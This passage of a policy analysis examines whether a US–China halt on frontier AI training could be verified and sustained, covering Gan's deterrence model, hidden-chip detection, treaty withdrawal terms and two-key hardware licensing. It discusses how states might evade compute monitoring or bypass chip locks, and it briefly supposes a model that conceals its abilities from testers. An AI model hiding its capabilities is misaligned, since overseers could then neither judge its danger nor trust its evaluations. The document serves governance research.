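- 3.2 for advancing while the rival stays paused
- 2.5 if both stay paused
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for staying paused while the rival advances

These values combine the risk of catastrophe, the cost of development and the benefit of strategic control. Gan chose them as an illustration and acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence.

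Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5. Monitoring can change this, because a government that catches its rival in time can restart, which leaves the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. If m is the average number of times a month that monitors would expose a breakout, and w is the response window in months, deterrence requires:

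m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, the monthly chance of detection, m, has to be at least 0.032, which gives a 32% chance of catching a cheat within the year. At that minimum, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying.

Both countries must also be willing to bear the cost of monitoring. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27m, where m is the level of monitoring. Neither will therefore accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The halt is supportable as long as it needs no more monitoring than this, which requires a response window of at least 6.89 months.

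| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the halt after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The change comes in month 18.9.

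Even before then, the halt can fail. Suppose China expects the United States to cheat. If China stays paused, it has a 32% chance of finding out in time and getting a payoff of 1.0, and a 68% chance of getting 0.6, for an average of about 0.73. Racing from the start would give it 1.0. The United States can reason the same way about China. Mutual racing is therefore still an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by stopping alone. Two governments that both prefer the halt could abandon it because each expects the other to.

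The deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because a government that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. A 32% chance of failure may be enough to discourage a calculating rival, but not to reassure anyone who thinks a single breakout could be catastrophic. Under Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 5% at the start of the pause would require an m of 0.25, about four and a half times the most that either country would accept.

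### What moves the date

Month 18.9 is a result of the chosen inputs, not a forecast. Gan varies them one at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the halt is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| A country needs two months to restart after catching a breakout | 10.9 |
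| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's own breakout also gets faster, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

Under matched safety research, the follower agrees to do as much safety work as the leader and lets the leader verify it. This makes the halt safer and therefore more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. A response window of 5.44 months is then enough. The benefit disappears if verifying the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

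Gan's pause lasts 36 months. The 31.8 figure for cheaper monitoring is the month after which a cheat could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, not the month in which the halt collapses.

A slow response could be a particular problem for the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, says Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If American officials spent two months debating the evidence, the halt would be supportable for less than a year in Gan's example.

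Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China is not in that position, but it may be stronger than the follower in Gan's main example, whose own research is equivalent to using 1.7% of the leader's computing power. By Epoch AI's count, China has about a seventh of the United States' computing power, which under Gan's assumptions would give it about 37% of the American research capacity. Gan finds that a halt is supportable until month 8.0 if the follower has 27% of the leader's research capacity, and until month 2.5 if it has 42%. A halt between the United States and China might therefore be supportable for only a few months at the assumed cost of monitoring.

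The halt can be hard to sustain whether governments think AI is more or less dangerous. In the scenario behind the model, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If governments believed that, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart would not be believable. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be less deadly and the threat would become believable, but the halt would then be supportable only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the first day, but the halt is worth so little that it is supportable only until month 0.1.

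Gan's definition of a successful breakout may also be too broad, because it includes any case in which the follower overtakes the leader's paused models. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits the full 36 months and then restarts is still the first to reach AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only being first to that level mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

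### A halt with no end date

Gan does not model a two-key rule, but the equations suggest that each time a government refused a restart, a breakout would become faster, because computing power would keep growing during the longer pause. Extending Gan's main example past month 24 gives a catch-up time of about 3.5 months at month 36, 2.0 at month 48 and 1.1 at month 60. Deterring a breakout at that point would require an m of about 0.35, more than six times what either country would pay.

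An open-ended halt would also lack the protection of a scheduled restart. In the example with cheaper monitoring, a 36-month pause could last its full length, but a pause with no end date would become unsupportable at about month 37. A distant end date would hardly help. When Gan doubled the planned pause from 36 to 72 months in a version of the model with slower AI progress, the last supportable month stayed at 19.1.

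A cautious government could still have good reasons to refuse. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3%, if both countries comply. These figures assume that the first country to finish makes the other's AI harmless. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

The two-key rule could also hinder the response that deters cheating. In the model, a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own training, but the rule, read literally, would require the rival's consent to restart. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice to withdraw lawfully, which is as long as the response window at the start of Gan's pause. The draft does allow sabotage and military strikes, but a government might be more reluctant to use these than to restart training. A treaty could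 solve this by suspending the two-key rule as soon as one side produced agreed evidence of a breakout.

The most direct remedy would be to limit chips. In Gan's equations, the response window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so it would stay the same length if both countries froze their chip stocks. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up to the AI Futures Project's scenario, raises a similar option, in which Plan A would limit computing power instead of algorithms and be easier to enforce. But China would probably reject a freeze as an attempt to contain it.

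The five-year pause in *AI 2040* would also outlast Gan's dates. By Gan's main example, the last supportable month would fall in the second year of that pause, and matched safety research would move it only to the start of the third. The comparison is rough because Gan's pause begins at a much lower level of AI. Under Plan A, the countries would also be nearly equal by 2035, which shortens the response window and makes the pause harder to sustain. But each could deter the other by threatening to disable its chips, a faster and harsher response than restarting. A two-key halt of the same length without that threat would probably be harder to sustain.

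### Finding hidden chips

Gan represents monitoring as a single number, but real inspectors would have to find chips, check what they were doing and watch for better training methods. Finding the chips is the easiest of these tasks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because governments can track the hardware or change its design.

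About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly from their electricity use and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia.

The missing 1.5% could still amount to about 330,000 H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million at the end of 2025. If one government had them all in working data centres, it could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about five weeks. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a lower estimate, that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With 0.1% of the 2025 stock, the same run would take about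 17 months.

Rodriguez and Cox report that a secret project could not keep pace with the legal ones. That is reassuring under Plan A, where legal projects advance until 2035. Under a complete halt, however, the legal projects would not advance, so a secret project that made any progress would gain on them.

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much monitors miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts public allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, including a case in which American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. To estimate the total, the paper assumes a median of 25% for the share of diversion that comes to light, with a range from 10% to 80%. Gan's example needs a 32% chance of catching a breakout within the response window, so the median would fall slightly short, even though it includes diversion discovered at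 any time. However, the smugglers were mostly trying to evade export controls rather than a treaty with inspectors, and a government could hide chips better than a broker can.

Satellites are better at finding big sites than small ones. In *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI told 404 Media that it can miss data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of computing power. At the ratio of computing power to electricity that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, 100 megawatts would run about 48,000 H100-equivalents, which could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about eight months. Even when Epoch AI finds a site, its estimate of cooling capacity can be off by a factor of two.

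If inspectors tracked new chips from the factory, a secret project would have to rely on ageing chips, and its computing power would not double every six months as Gan assumes it would. The date in Gan's model would then come later, perhaps much later. But Barnett warns that governments expecting a halt might stockpile unmonitored chips.

### Checking what chips do and what researchers know

Inspectors at a declared data centre would have to tell permitted work from prohibited training without learning too many secrets. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that inspectors would not have to prevent every violation. A government that wants its cheating to stay secret will hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, is high enough. This reasoning is close to Gan's model, and it makes the technical problem easier because inspectors could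 check random samples instead of everything.

The tools are still at an early stage. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build prototypes, set up test hardware and construct a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power without the other country's help. If the two governments do not trust the tools, Barnett proposes, as a last resort, that they switch chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm they have no power. That would be convincing, but it would stop people from using existing models.

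Distributed training would make all of this harder because it spreads a run over many small clusters, each of which might be legal. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent government might disguise that traffic.

Better algorithms are the hardest problem, because they reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. The MIRI draft leaves up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the lowest rate Barnett cites, then after two years it would still take about 220 years to repeat the largest run of 2025 on those chips. At the highest rate, sixtyfold a year, it would take under seven months. Progress should slow during a halt, since much of it depends on large experiments, but Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than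 a few months would probably need limits on research too.

Inspectors could enforce those limits by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so their disappearance into a secret programme might attract attention. But some of them could move abroad, and a government might refuse inspectors access to classified work even if it was complying. Monitoring researchers would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research.

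Barnett considers loss of control over existing chips difficult to reverse and continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Nobody knows how many hidden chips or which new method would make a halt unenforceable, so the two governments might keep trusting a halt that had already stopped working.

### When inspection is itself a threat

Better monitoring has a drawback that Gan's model leaves out. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an arms control agreement must let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their government would gain by attacking or by arming itself. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

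Coe and Vaynman show that two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspection revealed only whether each side was complying. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would gain no head start, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. On their account, the other information that inspectors pick up prevents agreement.

The main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A government that blocked an AI inspection to protect other secrets could face the same suspicion.

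Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where the danger to their other secrets seemed small.

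The same pattern would probably apply to AI. A data centre with 100,000 chips is like a warship in that it is large and slow to build. A new training method is more like a cyber weapon, which Coe and Vaynman cite as hard to limit without intrusive inspection because it looks so much like civilian technology. They also expect inspections to be riskier for closed states and at military sites. China would therefore have more to fear from inspectors in general, but the United States would have plenty to lose if inspectors saw its companies' training code or entered data centres that also did military work.

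These attitudes can change. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a new leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement, sometimes with light monitoring and sometimes with intensive inspections. But a halt would need more intrusive checks over time, because smaller clusters would become dangerous and there would be less time to respond. Governments that accepted inspections in the first year might refuse the stricter ones needed by the fifth.

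Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre, and Coe and Vaynman consider the budget for inspectors negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. The larger obstacle is that monitoring would reveal information about each side to the other. If that made monitoring twice as burdensome as Gan assumes, neither country would agree to enough monitoring, even on the first day of the halt.

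## What happens when one government changes its assessment

Monitoring can show that a government is complying with a halt, but it can't ensure that the government will continue to believe in the halt. A government might comply fully for ten years and then decide that training had become safe, or approve a restart and regret it within months. Its options would then depend on how long its consent lasts.

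Consent can be permanent, revocable or time-limited. Permanent consent binds a government until both governments agree to change it. A government can withdraw revocable consent on its own, either immediately or after a notice period. Time-limited consent expires on a set date unless both governments renew it. Negotiators could choose one kind for the halt and another for the restart.

| Situation | Permanent consent | Revocable consent | Time-limited consent |
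|---|---|---|---|
| The US is ready to restart and China is not | The halt continues | The US can leave the halt | The halt ends on its expiry date |
| China becomes alarmed after a joint restart | Training continues until the US agrees to stop | China can stop training | Training continues until the approval expires |
| A new US government rejects the halt | The US stays bound | The US can leave the halt | The US waits for the expiry date |
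| The two read the same evidence differently | Whatever is in force continues | The less worried government can leave a halt, and the more worried one can stop a restart | Whatever is in force continues until it expires |

The two countries could swap places in any row.

### One government is ready to restart first

If neither country could withdraw from the halt, the United States could restart training only by persuading China or offering it something in return. A right to leave would strengthen the US position considerably, because China might prefer a restart with Chinese inspectors present to the United States leaving and training without them. Making it easier to leave the halt therefore weakens each country's veto over a restart.

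China's answer would also depend on whether it could later revoke its approval. Suppose Chinese officials think a restart has an 85% chance of being safe, and value a safe restart at 10 points on an arbitrary scale. They value a dangerous restart at −100 points if training continues, but only −20 if they can stop it in time. Permanent approval is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so China refuses. Approval that China can revoke is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5, so it agrees.

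This depends on China noticing the danger in time. If half of all dangerous restarts gave no warning until it was too late, revocable approval would be worth −0.5, and China would refuse again. The value of a one-year trial would usually fall between those of permanent and revocable approval, since China might see the danger early but still have to wait for the year to end.

### One government becomes alarmed after a restart

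Suppose the two governments raise the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP, and on 3 March 2035 Chinese testers find that a new American model conceals some of its abilities. Under the MIRI draft, an emergency cut back to 10²⁴ that day would lapse on 2 April if American officials thought the finding was a fluke and withheld their approval.

China could still refuse to sign for new runs, but that might not stop a run it had already approved. If the emergency limit interrupted a run that had just begun on 10,000 H100s, the company could resume in April and finish about three weeks later.

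Leaving the agreement would make China's position worse. China would lose its veto and its inspectors, and it would have to give up its own large clusters while American training continued. Article XII's protective actions probably wouldn't help either, because a run within a jointly approved limit would be hard to describe as a violation aimed at superintelligence.

Time-limited approval would give China a date on which training had to stop, but the approvals would need to be short. If they lasted a year and China became alarmed halfway through, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete nearly eight runs of 10²⁵ FLOP before the approval expired. The MIRI draft could protect an alarmed government better by requiring inspectors to sign again at several points during each run.

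### A new government reverses its predecessor

US AI policy has already changed this way. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above a certain size, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still counts the order as a useful precedent because it showed that a government could administer such reporting.

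A change of president can reverse US participation in an international agreement. The United States joined the Paris Agreement on climate change under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden, and gave notice of withdrawal again in Trump's second term. The agreement survived, partly because a few years of extra emissions make only a modest difference to the climate. If the United States left an AI halt for four years, American companies could have time to train several generations of models, which would still exist even if the next president rejoined.

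A halt that lasted 30 years would span at least seven presidential elections. If each had a one-in-ten chance of producing a president determined to leave, the chance of getting at least one would be about 52%. China's leadership changes less often, but a new leader there could also decide to leave.

In American practice, joining a treaty is also harder than leaving one. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without the Senate vote that joining a treaty requires, and a court dismissed a lawsuit by 32 House members who objected. Congress could try to prevent this, as it did in 2023 when it passed a law barring the president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. No president has yet tested that law in court.

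If consent were permanent, a new government could not withdraw from the halt, at least on paper. But a more cautious government also could not withdraw its predecessor's approval of a restart. Somebody who favours caution should therefore want consent to the halt to be permanent and consent to the restart to be revocable.

### Both governments read the same evidence differently

Two competent governments can see the same test result and reach opposite decisions. Suppose a new model passes a test for deception that 95% of safe models and 40% of dangerous models pass. American officials who had put the chance that it was dangerous at 10% should lower their estimate to about 4.5%. Chinese officials who started at 50% should lower theirs to about 30%. If each government would accept a risk of up to 5%, the United States would approve the restart and China would refuse.

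More evidence could bring the two governments' estimates closer. If the model passed four such tests, and the tests were independent, the Chinese estimate would fall to about 3%. But if China would accept a risk of only 1% while the United States would accept 5%, they could still disagree about resuming training even if they agreed on the probability.

Letting either government withdraw its consent works badly if this applies to both the halt and the restart. The more confident government could leave the halt, and after both agreed to restart, the more worried one could stop training. The rules would keep changing even though nobody had learned anything new. Time limits would at least make both governments reassess on a known date. The most useful precaution might be for each government to write down, before the tests, which results would change its decision.

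### Leaving under Article XV

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, but Article XV lets a party leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing government judges this for itself. It must then:

1. Give the technical body 12 months' notice.
2. Spend those months helping inspectors to certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves.
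3. Move its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chipmaking machines abroad, under control that the Executive Council approves, or disable them permanently.

After leaving, the country would still be open to protective actions if it appeared to be working on superintelligence.

A government that wanted to withdraw in order to train frontier models would therefore have to give up the chips it needed. This makes lawful withdrawal pointless for that purpose, but it doesn't make unlawful withdrawal any harder.

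It is hard to see who could enforce Article XV against the United States or China. The technical body would have inspectors but no armed forces. If the United States gave notice that it was leaving, it would presumably keep its seat on the Council during the notice year, so it could block every proposal about where its chips should go. China could impose sanctions or, at the extreme, attack American data centres, but the United States has nuclear weapons. China would most plausibly respond by resuming its own training. If China left instead, the United States would face much the same choice.

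An American departure would also apparently leave China as the Council's only member. China could then meet the consensus requirement alone and change the limits for every country that remained.

One reader of the draft raised a related objection in an online exchange with its authors, asking what superpower would hand over power it could never take back. The reader called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and pointed out that after the Second World War the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic weapons. One author admitted having little confidence in the particular terms but expected leaving to be unattractive, because members would have chips to run existing models, while outsiders would either have no chips or risk the coalition disrupting their work.

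The reader accepted this but still doubted that a president could persuade the politicians and business leaders who supported the government to accept a permanent loss of power. The answer to this doubt works well for most countries, which would face the United States and China together. It is much weaker for the United States, which would face only China and whose companies design most of the chips. It also assumes that leaders are very worried about superintelligence, but a government would most likely leave because it had stopped worrying.

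### Twelve months' notice or four

Finke proposes that a country give four months' notice before withdrawing, and does not require it to give up its chips. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice as soon as construction began could resume training in time to stay ahead.

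Four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Finke cites. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

The twelve-month notice period gives the country that stays more time to negotiate or prepare, while the four-month period helps the country that feels it has to leave. The longer period would help China prepare for an American departure only if China could use it, and under the MIRI draft China would still need American consent to raise the limit during the notice year. A simple improvement would be to release both countries from the halt on the same day. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required two years' notice, worked this way. When Japan gave notice in 1934, the treaty ended for all its members at the end of 1936.

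### How four nuclear treaties failed to hold a country

Withdrawal clauses have a poor record of keeping a determined government in a treaty:

| Treaty | How it ended or lost a member | Reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | The US gave six months' notice in December 2001 | It needed defences against terrorists and "rogue states" | The US built missile defences, and Russia abandoned another arms treaty, START II |
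| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 | Hostile American policy and a resolution by the nuclear inspectorate | A first nuclear test in 2006, then UN sanctions |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | The US gave six months' notice in February 2019 | Russia had violated it | In 2025 Russia said it would no longer keep to the limits either |
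| New START (2010) | It expired in February 2026 | Its one permitted extension had run out | No treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the closest precedent for a new government changing its assessment. The treaty had no end date, and Russia wanted to keep it. The Bush administration withdrew because it judged that a treaty designed for the Cold War prevented the United States from defending itself against newer threats, and Russia had no way to stop the withdrawal.

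The United States respected both notice periods, but it used them to prepare. Builders broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska two days after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in June 2002. In 2019, 16 days after the United States left the INF Treaty, the Pentagon tested a missile the treaty would have banned. Companies expecting an AI halt to end could also have their chips, data and code ready for the first day. This is a good reason to stop a departing country from preparing, as Article XV tries to do, but neither missile treaty required the United States to give up what it needed to take these steps.

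North Korea's case is the most worrying. It first gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In 2003 it counted those earlier days towards the treaty's three-month notice period and claimed that it could leave the next day. Many governments still consider the withdrawal invalid. They imposed severe penalties on North Korea, a small, poor country, but it built nuclear weapons anyway. Scher and colleagues concede in their notes that the consequences were not enough to stop it.

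New START is the best test of time-limited consent. The United States and Russia agreed to a five-year extension shortly before the treaty was due to expire in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, and the treaty ended in 2026 without a replacement. The expiry date prompted the governments to act once, when relations allowed it, but could not make them agree on a successor.

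### Changed circumstances in treaty law

A government might also argue that the world had changed so much that the agreement no longer bound it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this only if the change was fundamental and the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

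A new opinion about AI risk would probably fail this test. The parties to a halt would expect their understanding of AI to improve, since that would be one reason for halting. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Hungary, which wanted to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. The court held that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen.

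Finke thinks the case would be stronger if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. Even then, the American and Chinese governments might disagree about whether the chance was realistic, and no court could automatically settle the dispute. China is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States signed but did not ratify it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

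Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally can't leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Article 54 lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all agree. A halt treaty with no withdrawal clause would therefore give the US and China each a legal veto over the other's exit, but no better way to enforce it.

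### Chips that need two signatures

Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of their draft. The two countries could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. They could also place their data centres in third countries that could seize them, an idea similar to Plan A's. Or they could make new chips with locks that need regular approval from both governments. If one country left the agreement, the other could withhold its approval.

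Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a detailed design for such a lock, called offline licensing. Petrie designed it for American export controls, but suggests that several regulators could have to sign each licence, so that a thief would need more than one secret key. With the United States and China as the two signatories, it would work like this:

1. **Issue.** The chip's owner sends its identification number to both governments. Each adds a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, to a small file. The file names the chip and contains a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles.
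2. **Checking.** The chip confirms that the licence names it, that both signatures are genuine and that the serial number is higher than any it has already used. It can do this without an internet connection.
3. **Expiry.** The chip subtracts each clock cycle from its allowance. At zero it stops and looks for another licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second.
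4. **Refusal.** A government that wants to stop the chip withholds its next signature. The chip keeps working until its current licence runs out and then halts.

Under a treaty that exists only on paper, once both governments have approved training, neither can stop it alone. These chips need new approvals from both governments every week to continue training, so either government can stop it by not renewing its approval.

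*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a licence is valid with a signature from any one of several major states. A chip would stop working only if all of them refused to sign. With two states, neither could disable the other's chips, but an alarmed government could no longer stop its rival.

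The length of each licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. For a cluster of 10,000 H100s working at half speed:

| Length of licence | Training the cluster could do after the last signature |
|---|---|
| One day | 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| One week | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 90 days | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A 30-day licence would let the cluster finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP after one government had refused to renew. Owners could also store unused licences to continue training for longer. Petrie proposes making chips prove they have used their old licences before they receive new ones.

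### How refusal could become coercion

Petrie's basic lock controls a whole chip, so if China stopped signing licences during a tariff dispute, companies could no longer use American chips to train models or to answer customers' questions. The United States could refuse to sign for Chinese chips in return, but it would lose about seven times as much AI computing power as China. China would therefore have strong economic leverage that it could use without breaking the agreement.

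A more advanced design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), might limit this. It adds a second processor that supervises the AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could enforce rules on the chip's use, such as blocking a training run above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the engineering options.

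Under Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, all the approving states would have to sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the device would lock if nobody had installed a new set. Aarne and Petrie recognise that one state could then hold "the entire system hostage" by refusing to sign. They would let a smaller group, such as a majority of the approving states, extend the old rules.

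That remedy doesn't work with only two states, because a majority of two is two. If both had to sign an extension, either could still shut everything down by refusing. If one signature were enough, either could keep the old rules in force indefinitely, even if the other had come to think them dangerous. A government could even agree to stricter rules in public and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips report which rules they are running, or numbering signatures so that a state could not issue two conflicting signatures.

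A better solution would be for chips to revert to permanent basic rules when a licence expired. The chips could still run models both governments had already approved, and small clusters could run any workload. China's refusal would then stop American frontier training without disrupting hospitals and businesses. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very difficult to build into early versions. They also doubt that major states would accept an indefinite ban on frontier research, even with this protection.

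Another option is a ratchet, under which rules could only become more permissive. Developers would not have to worry about a government suddenly tightening the limits. But a government that became alarmed after training resumed could not tighten them again, so a ratchet is a poor fit for a technology whose dangers may appear late.

The worst case is that one country secretly learns to bypass the lock on its own chips. If China did this, it could train freely while refusing to sign licences for American chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that even the possibility might make an agreement that relies on locks unacceptable. They conclude that an agreement in which chips only report their activity would probably be more stable, because a country that caught its rival cheating could resume training at once. Locks make consent easiest to revoke, but they may also make the agreement harder to trust.

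### What is ready in late 2026

Nobody has built a system in which two governments jointly control a training run. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware in April 2026, and the ones most relevant here are far apart:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Deployable now |
| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term |
| Off-switches and licences built into chips | Needs research and development |
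| Training runs that several parties must sign | Speculative, with no prototype |

Joint control also raises practical questions that nobody has settled, such as who would keep the keys and what should happen if one signatory didn't reply. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, treats whoever holds the key that signs licences as the real governing authority. A two-key treaty would need to specify which American and Chinese officials would hold the keys.

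The technology for basic licences is closer to ready. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could add them to existing chips through a firmware update within a year, since Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. But a well-equipped attacker could defeat them by tampering with the chip, and a government could decline to install the update.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tougher design with thousands of small locks spread across each chip. Each lock would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. But designing and replacing chips takes years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such controls, then four more years for them to become widespread enough. By that estimate, work that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

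Current policy focuses mostly on locating chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (1 December 2026) reported that Nvidia would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory. Its co-sponsor Bill Foster said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster also wants to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, which Reuters described as technically harder than checking their location.

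Another American bill would create off-switches for models instead of chips. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. Only the American government would have that power, so the bill is not a precedent for sharing it with China.

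Nvidia has strongly opposed kill switches. Its security chief, David Reber, argued that a single built-in control would attract attackers and damage trust in American technology, Tom's Hardware reported. He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a failed 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access. The Chinese government also distrusts American controls. It summoned Nvidia over a proposal to track chips, according to Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Urges US Lawmakers to Drop Absurd Chip-Tracking Mandates amid Chinese Scrutiny*.

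An openly published design would address the complaint about secret access, though attackers could still target it. To address distrust between the governments, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two supervising processors in each device, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both governments would also have to trust the enclosure around the two processors, perhaps by putting one country's enclosure inside the other's.
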